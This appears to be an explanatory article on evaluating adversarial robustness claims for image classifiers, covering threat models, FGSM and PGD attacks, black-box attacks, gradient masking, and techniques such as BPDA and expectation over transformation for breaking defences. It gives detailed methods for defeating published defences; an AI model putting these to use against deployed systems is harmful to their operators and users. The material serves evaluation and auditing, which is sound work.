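# Evaluating adversarial robustness claims: tests for gradient masking and standards for third-party audits

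## What does a robustness claim say, and why can a failed attack mislead?

An adversarial example is an input changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The limit is often so small that a person would not notice the change. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the subject back to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing the emails. The name came about ten years later, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks misread images after barely visible changes. Researchers then proposed many defences, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers soon showed that most of the defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Buyers, auditors and regulators face the same problem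 of unreliable evaluations when they judge a robustness claim.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The changed picture looks the same as the original to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the changed picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

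Changes this small matter because they add up. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If a sum has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, steps of 0.007 increase the sum by 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little because the increases and decreases tend to cancel, so the attacker has to know which way to push each input.

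### Threat models and budgets

A robustness claim can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. "This model is robust" could be made testable by rewriting it as "On these 1,000 images the classifier keeps 50% accuracy against an attacker who has its weights and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255."

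An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). An attack on a malware detector matters mainly if it makes a malicious program pass as harmless.

Attacks range in how much knowledge of the model they require, from white-box attacks, which use its weights, code and gradients, to black-box attacks, which use only its outputs or examples made on another model. White-box evaluation has become the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, as long as a replaceable key stays secret.

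What the attacker may change is usually a matter of distance. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance between the two images. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest distance the threat model allows.

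The choice of distance measure affects which changes count as small. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every value by 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ limit for this set, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.031 and the $\ell_2$ distance is 1.74. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. The second change far exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit but is smaller than the first in $\ell_2$ distance.

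An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a developer claims robustness up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, an adversarial example at distance 2 may be worth knowing about, but it does not contradict the claim. For the same reason, attack success rates from different threat models should not be ranked together, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, notes for backdoors and adversarial patches. Small-distance budgets also don't describe most real attackers, who can rotate an image or put a sticker on a sign. Carlini and colleagues defend these budgets because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, although robustness within them does not imply safety in those settings.

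The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change the input, but not how much effort the attacker puts into finding a change that works. That effort is the search budget, which can be measured in steps, restarts, queries or compute.

### How an attack searches

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

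$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases both an attack and a defence on this maximisation problem. The defence, adversarial training, looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the maximisation.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, is a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone rose a little. A white-box attacker gets the whole list from one pass forward and one pass backward through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda, uses only the signs and takes a single step of full size:

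$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a simple two-class linear model this step is the worst permitted change. A deep network bends, so the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

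Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget that simply means clipping. Take a pixel value of 0.500, a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.010. Three steps upward bring the value to 0.530, a fourth brings it to 0.540, and the projection cuts it back to 0.531. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends only if one flips the sign.)

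PGD can stop at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, attackers restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for several images, on networks with and without adversarial training, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that PGD never reaches. They tested fairly conventional networks on two small image sets, so their results are weak evidence about a model whose defence changes the shape of the loss.

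An attacker without the weights cannot compute $\nabla_x L$ directly, but has other ways in. Black-box attacks form three families.

Score-based attacks use the model's confidence values. The attacker submits slightly different copies of an image and works out from the scores which changes help the attack. Testing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image separately, once up and once down, would take 6,144 queries to estimate a single gradient. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, a method that needs fewer queries. It shifts all the values at once in a random pattern, then in the opposite pattern, compares the two scores and averages over many pairs.

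In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for instance, starts with an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. It needs many more queries than a score-based attack, but it often finds adversarial examples about as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do.

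A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that this requires little access. They trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's commercial services, got labels for 800 images from each and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then ran FGSM on the substitute, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images and Google's 88.94%.

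### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It is always measured against a particular attack, though headlines and product sheets tend to omit which one.

If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack, its clean accuracy is 90%. A weak attack breaks 400 of those 900, so 500 survive and the robust accuracy is 50%. A stronger attack under the same threat model breaks 800, so 100 survive and the robust accuracy is 10%. The model did not change between the two measurements. At least 400 of the 500 images that survived the weak attack had adversarial examples within the budget that the weak attack failed to find.

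Even 10% need not be the true figure. The weak attack may have broken a few images that the stronger one missed. If there were 20 of these, the two attacks together broke 820 images and the robust accuracy is at most 8%. The general rule is short. Let $R_A$ be the robust accuracy under an attack $A$ that respects the budget, and $R^*$ the robust accuracy under the best possible attack. An image that survives every permitted change also survives the change that $A$ chose, so

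$$R^* \le R_A.$$

Testing on more images does not correct the error from a weak attack. In ordinary testing, error comes mainly from random sampling, which for a measured accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images amounts to about three percentage points either way. A weak attack's error always makes the model look more robust than it is. The attack above was off by at least 40 points and would have been just as far off on a million images. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true risk and the risk that a given attack measures the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

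Gaps of this size occur in published work. Uesato and colleagues re-examined two defences that had each scored 75%. Under a stronger attack, PixelDefend fell below 10% on CIFAR-10, and a denoiser for the large photograph collection ImageNet fell to 0%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a fixed package, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one model, a version that needed slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

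AutoAttack then became the standard test for a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), which also lists the result of any other attack that lowers a model's score. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), Liu, Peng and Tang tried new combinations of attacks on 45 leading entries and beat the best known evaluation for 29 of them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no way exists. In the example with 1,000 images, a claim of 50% robust accuracy is refuted once anyone breaks 401 of the 900 correctly classified images, because fewer than 500 then remain correct. No number of failed attacks can establish the claim, since only a proof, or certificate, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

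Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates a defender's temptation to block only the known attack with a cipher that rotates every letter by 13 places. Someone breaks it by rotating the letters back, so the designer switches to 14 places. The old attack now fails every time, but the cipher is just as weak as before.

A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness, and how much depends on who tried and how. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. They broke six completely and one partially. They could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training below the claimed level. This is decent evidence for that defence, because the attackers understood it and had good reason to break it. But the accuracy they measured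 is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

### Gradient masking

An image that survives a gradient attack may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or it may have one that the attack missed, perhaps because the search was too short or the step size was wrong. A more troublesome possibility is gradient masking, a state in which the model's own gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Masking hides these examples from gradient attacks without reducing their number.

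Some models learn to mask their gradients during training. In others the masking comes from how the defence is built, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, the defence may include a processing step that has no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues call this special case obfuscated gradients. Seven of the nine conference defences they examined had obfuscated gradients, and those were the seven they broke, in whole or in part.

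The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot and colleagues, and one of their experiments shows the effect. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM on the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time. When they ran FGSM on a substitute model and transferred the images, the success rate was 38.54%. The transfer attack used less knowledge of the classifier but succeeded almost four times as often, so the classifier had adversarial examples that a single step along its own gradient did not find. A single step is a weak test, and PGD on the same classifier might have found more of them. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the transfer attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time at that budget.

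In 2016, Papernot and colleagues described gradient masking as the construction of a model that "does not have useful gradients", which is broader than the definition above. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example. This classifier has no gradient for an attack to follow, so it masks its gradients under their definition whether or not adversarial examples exist within the budget. Under the narrower definition, it masks its gradients only if such examples exist, and an evaluator cannot tell whether they do from flat or missing gradients alone.

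## How do a model's gradients become useless to an attack?

A gradient attack uses the model's gradient to find which way to change each pixel value. It can't find this direction reliably if the gradient is missing or wrong, changes at random from one run to the next, or is too small or too large to compute with. Athalye and colleagues call these shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. They developed a technique against each, and all three give the attacker a better gradient without changing the model under attack.

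### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient either does not exist or is incorrect, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 all become 0.4, so a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. But increasing 0.43 by 0.031, a common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, gives 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. The classifier receives a change of 0.1, about three times the attacker's change, so the rounding hides adversarial examples from PGD and may make them more harmful.

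The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, rounding included, to compute the loss. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the derivative of the rounding step with the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. Let $g$ be the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier. If $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1, and this gives

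$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker takes the slope at 0.4 and uses it to move the 0.43. Each step is slightly off, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. But the forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times less effective against another.

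Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers could not run ordinary gradient attacks on bits, so they built their own attack and measured 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 0%. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. That is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack.

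BPDA can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient by design, and that attacks often do worse with it than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully. A report that BPDA did not break a model is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it also describes the function that BPDA substituted on the backward pass.

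### Stochastic gradients

Some defences change the input or the network at random on every run, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. The average is +0.2, so raising the value helps the attack on average, but an attacker who looks at a single run will lower it 40% of the time. Averaging 25 runs gives the wrong sign about 15% of the time, and averaging 101 runs does so about 2% of the time.

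Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging for all pixel values at once. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker maximises the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $k$ draws gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y).$$

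One of the defences in the 2018 study resized each ImageNet photograph to a random side length from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked small fixed sets of combinations, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues avoided this by drawing a few new combinations at each step of their attack. They reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The designers' attack had found changes to the images that worked for its fixed combinations but not for others.

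A defence can both shatter and randomise gradients. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, chosen partly at random. Athalye and colleagues attacked it and related input transformations by combining EOT with BPDA. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy in its designers' tests, but the combined attack reduced that to 0%.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

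Other defences clean the image in a loop, with each pass working on the previous one's output. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. Over 50 passes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about $10^{15}$ if each pass halves it, and grows by a factor of more than 600 million if each pass increases it by half.

Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Then

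$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),$$

and the attacker can search over $z$ with ordinary gradients. Imagine a cleaning loop that nudges two neighbouring pixel values towards each other until they are equal. The attacker sets $h(z) = (z, z)$. The two values are already equal, the loop has nothing to do, and the slope for $z$ is the sum of the slopes for the two pixels. The resulting image still has to stay within the perturbation budget.

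Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. For each input, the defence searches for a generated picture close to it and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues found generated pictures that were close to the original digits and that the classifier got wrong. A perfect search would return such pictures unchanged, so the idea behind the defence gives no protection. But the actual search is imperfect, and it altered the pictures enough to spoil the attack. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images. Some of the defence's measured robustness therefore came from the imprecision of its search.

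PixelDefend cleans images with a different kind of generative model. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. They ruled out an attack through the whole system because gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

### Saturation

Gradients can also vanish in a single layer, through rounding. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Croce and Hein give its gradient as

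$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

If a model gives two classes logits of 200 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probability of the wrong class is about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores that probability as 0 and the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. The loss is then $-\log 1 = 0$. Both multipliers in the gradient are also 0, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

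A very small gradient would not have stopped PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the attack uses only the signs, and $10^{-87}$ has the same sign as 10. Rounding the gradient to zero stopped the attack because it removed the sign along with the size.

The attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. The logits become 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss becomes 0.13. The multipliers in the gradient are now −0.12 and +0.12. The division also shrinks the slopes of the logits by a factor of 100 but doesn't change their signs. It doesn't change which logit is larger either, so the predicted class is the same for every input, and any adversarial example found this way also fools the original model.

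Defensive distillation, a well-known early defence, produced logits of this size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the developer first trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, again at temperature $T$, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is used. The second network has learned logits about $T$ times larger than usual to make up for the division, and these now enter the softmax undivided.

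Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on handwritten digits with $T = 100$. The mean total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time against the defence. It worked on the logits directly and gave all changes in them equal weight, even those that didn't affect the output. When they switched to the gradient of the output, that gradient vanished. They then divided the logits by 100, made one more small change to how the attack chose pixels, and succeeded on 96.4% of the images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

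Saturation also occurred in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. When Croce and Hein attacked it using PGD on the cross-entropy loss, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and accuracy fell only to 78.94%. With the same number of steps and restarts, PGD on the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit reduced accuracy to about 40%. This gap does not pass through the softmax, but it still scales with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that divides one logit gap by another, so that the scale cancels out, and built it into AutoAttack.

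Athalye and colleagues list numerical instability as a cause of shattered gradients, while Croce and Hein describe saturation as a case of vanishing gradients. Choosing the right remedy matters more than the name. For example, averaging gradients over many runs doesn't help with a saturated model, because every run returns the same zero gradient.

### The 2018 study and its corrections

Athalye and colleagues took their nine cases from the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, leaving out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine had obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. One of the seven is a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers said they had not intended as a defence. The table gives some of their results.

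| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Images and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% (on a faulty copy) |
| PixelDefend, without adversarial training | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
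| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits, 0.005 (normalised $\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The robustness claim for adversarial training held up because the network's gradients were still useful to an attack. Gradient attacks found adversarial examples for a large share of the images, but not for more than Mądry and colleagues had already reported. They had trained the network against PGD and had run all the checks for masking that the study recommends. The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 16% accuracy, at a perturbation budget where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

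Two years later, one of the seven results needed correction. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random and, as designed, averages the output over many runs. Dhillon, one of its designers, and Carlini, who had written the copy that the 2018 study attacked, found that the copy left out the averaging. To keep the clean accuracy at 83% without it, Carlini had doubled a setting that controls how many neurons stay on, which weakened the defence. The original EOT attack did not work on a correct copy. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images.

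The defence was nevertheless masking its gradients. Adversarial examples made on the network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, more often than those from the white-box attack. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, with pruning on the forward pass but not on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The verdict was right, but the original evidence for it came from a different system. They discovered the mistake only because both teams had released their code. An auditor who rebuilds a product from its description could make the same mistake.

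The result for adversarial training has held up fairly well. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein also found in 2020 that the most robust models they tested used variants of adversarial training.

Defences that clean the image first have done worse. Newer ones use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Kassis and colleagues broke these defences in 2025 by computing the gradients correctly and taking enough random samples. Talluri also describes imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the attack's loss outweighs another, as a problem distinct from obfuscated gradients.

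### Masking that nobody designed

An evaluator can often spot obfuscated gradients by reading the code, where a rounding step or a cleaning loop is visible. Masking that a network learns in training is harder to notice because the network has an ordinary architecture and every operation in it may be differentiable.

One common cause is a shortcut in adversarial training. Making training examples with PGD is slow, so developers often use a single FGSM-like step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the training loss can then become low in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much. Or its loss surface may bend so sharply around each image that the single step lands somewhere harmless:

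$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

As one pixel's value changes, the loss might rise for the first 0.001 to the left and then fall, while to the right it dips briefly and then climbs steeply. The gradient at the starting point points left, so an attack that takes a full step of 0.031 in that direction ends where the loss is low and misses the adversarial example on the right.

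Tramèr and colleagues found that after one-step adversarial training, the gradients of an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, were larger on average than in the ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10) but no longer pointed in a useful direction. The cosine similarity between the changes that one-step and multi-step attacks made to an image, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A one-step white-box attack made the classifier misclassify 26.6% of test images, while changes computed on a separate, undefended network made it misclassify 36.3%. Changes computed on the adversarially trained classifier were also weaker than usual against other networks, so the classifier had learned to make the attack produce weaker changes.

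One proposed defense also trains the network on adversarial examples made using other, fixed models, because the network in training cannot influence how strong those examples are. An attacker can get past the sharp curvature of the loss around an image by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

The change from robustness to masking can happen suddenly in the middle of training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents a case in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training images, while the network remained robust to FGSM. There was little sign of the collapse from inside the training run. Pan measured accuracy every 100 batches, and over the interval in which the collapse began,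 accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

After the collapse, three-step PGD still measured 86% robust accuracy on a model that ten-step PGD defeated. The gradients were therefore misleading only for short attacks, and an evaluator who ran a few more steps would have seen the failure. Pan connects this to saturation. If the last layer widens the gap between the logits, clean predictions stay the same but the gradient shrinks exponentially, so attacks of a few steps stall.

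*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the training examples, arguing that FGSM changes inputs in too few directions while PGD's changes are more varied. *SORA* (2026) lists several remedies, including random starting points for the single step and a penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the permitted region.

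Masking can also come from training that has nothing to do with adversarial examples. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The usual training method caps the size of each training example's gradient at a clipping bound, then adds random noise. The noise is added only during training, so the finished model gives the same output every time and its gradients are not stochastic in the sense above. An earlier study found that some private models resisted gradient attacks better and reported this as a gain in robustness.

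Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested the idea on handwritten digits with two network designs. PGD's success rate on one design, trained with high noise and a high clipping bound, stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even with a large perturbation budget of 0.3. The other design showed no plateau under the same privacy settings, and its private models were easier to attack than the ordinary one. They concluded from these results, and from attacks that use no gradients, that masking caused the plateau. The experiments used only one simple set of images, but they show that the same privacy settings can mask the gradients of one network and not of another.

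Multi-step adversarial training can also produce masked gradients. TRADES, a widely used variant, adds a second term, weighted by $\beta$, to the ordinary loss on clean images. This term penalises the largest difference that an attack can create between the model's outputs on the clean and the changed image. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained such models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ten times for each combination of settings. They flagged a run as probably masked if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. PGD should normally reduce accuracy more, because a white-box attacker knows more about the model.

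With $\beta = 1$, Li and colleagues flagged all ten runs regardless of the other settings. With $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, they flagged all ten at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With $\beta = 6$, they flagged at most one run in ten. At the smallest batch size, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removed the problem for $\beta = 3$ but not for $\beta = 1$. They suspect that the network overfits to the attack that TRADES uses in training. In some epochs the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

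Chance also affects whether training produces gradient masking. Two of their runs differed only in the random seed. One scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the other scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Developers commonly use PGD to decide which version of a model to keep, and here they would have kept the second, which was about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack.

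## What do the five standard checks for gradient masking show?

Comparing PGD with Square Attack exposed the masked TRADES networks. The comparison is a version of one of five checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018. They listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
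- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

None of these warning signs should appear if the gradient attack works properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds on an image where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example. The cause may be masking or a badly configured attack, and the check alone doesn't show which. Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because two attacks can miss the same adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that their list might not cover every case of masking.

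Evaluators should compare attacks image by image, because totals can hide signs of gradient masking. Suppose PGD breaks 500 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack breaks 300, including 60 that PGD failed to break. Although PGD has the higher total, at least 12% of the 500 images that survived it have adversarial examples within the budget. A handful of such images is normal, since no attack is perfect, but 60 would be worth investigating.

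### One-step and iterative attacks

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should reach a loss at least as high as FGSM's. If FGSM reaches a higher loss, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum.

The evaluator should give FGSM and PGD the same images, loss and perturbation budget, and should also check PGD's step settings. If the budget is 0.031 and PGD takes ten steps of 0.001, PGD can change a pixel value by at most 0.010, while FGSM uses the full 0.031. FGSM may then succeed more often than PGD even if the model doesn't mask its gradients. To avoid this false alarm, the evaluator should let PGD take enough steps to cross the permitted region several times, and keep the best image it found instead of the last one.

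Comparing FGSM with PGD can miss masking when both attacks fail. In a saturated model whose gradient rounds to zero, neither attack has a direction to follow, so FGSM does not outperform PGD. Both attacks can also fail if the evaluator stops PGD too early. In Pan's case of catastrophic overfitting, neither FGSM nor three-step PGD worked.

### Black-box and white-box attacks

This check is probably the most useful of the five, because a black-box attack does not depend on the gradients that may be masked. But it is easy to run unfairly. The two attacks need the same images, perturbation budget and goal.

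Query attacks are slow, so evaluators are often tempted to run them on fewer images than PGD, for example 100 test images instead of 10,000. With 100 images, a measured accuracy of 50% can be off by about ten percentage points either way just because of which images were sampled. The evaluator also has to count successes the same way for both attacks, either as a share of all images or as a share of those the model classified correctly before the attack.

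A larger perturbation budget for the black-box attack than for the white-box attack can produce a false alarm, and a smaller one can hide masking. Differences in the attacker's goal can also skew the comparison because untargeted attacks are easier. An untargeted black-box attack may beat a targeted white-box attack even when the model's gradients are fine.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of both a warning and an uninformative pass. It trains networks that draw some of their weights at random on every run to spread their sensitivity evenly over the pixels. For the black-box attack, it uses ready-made adversarial examples from public repositories.

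On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, one of Bender and colleagues' networks kept 95.8% accuracy under PGD but only 59.8% on the ready-made examples. At least 36% of the digits therefore had adversarial examples that PGD missed. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that the network might be masking its gradients. They then added stored adversarial examples, made on an ordinary network, to the training set. Accuracy on the ready-made examples rose to 90.6%, which they regarded as roughly equal to the 94.5% under PGD.

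A sceptical auditor could reasonably doubt that the problem was solved at that point. The black-box attack still broke 9.4% of the digits, while PGD broke only 5.5%. Training on transferred examples also makes a network resist transferred examples in particular, so the gap may have narrowed because the black-box attack became weaker, not because the gradients became more useful.

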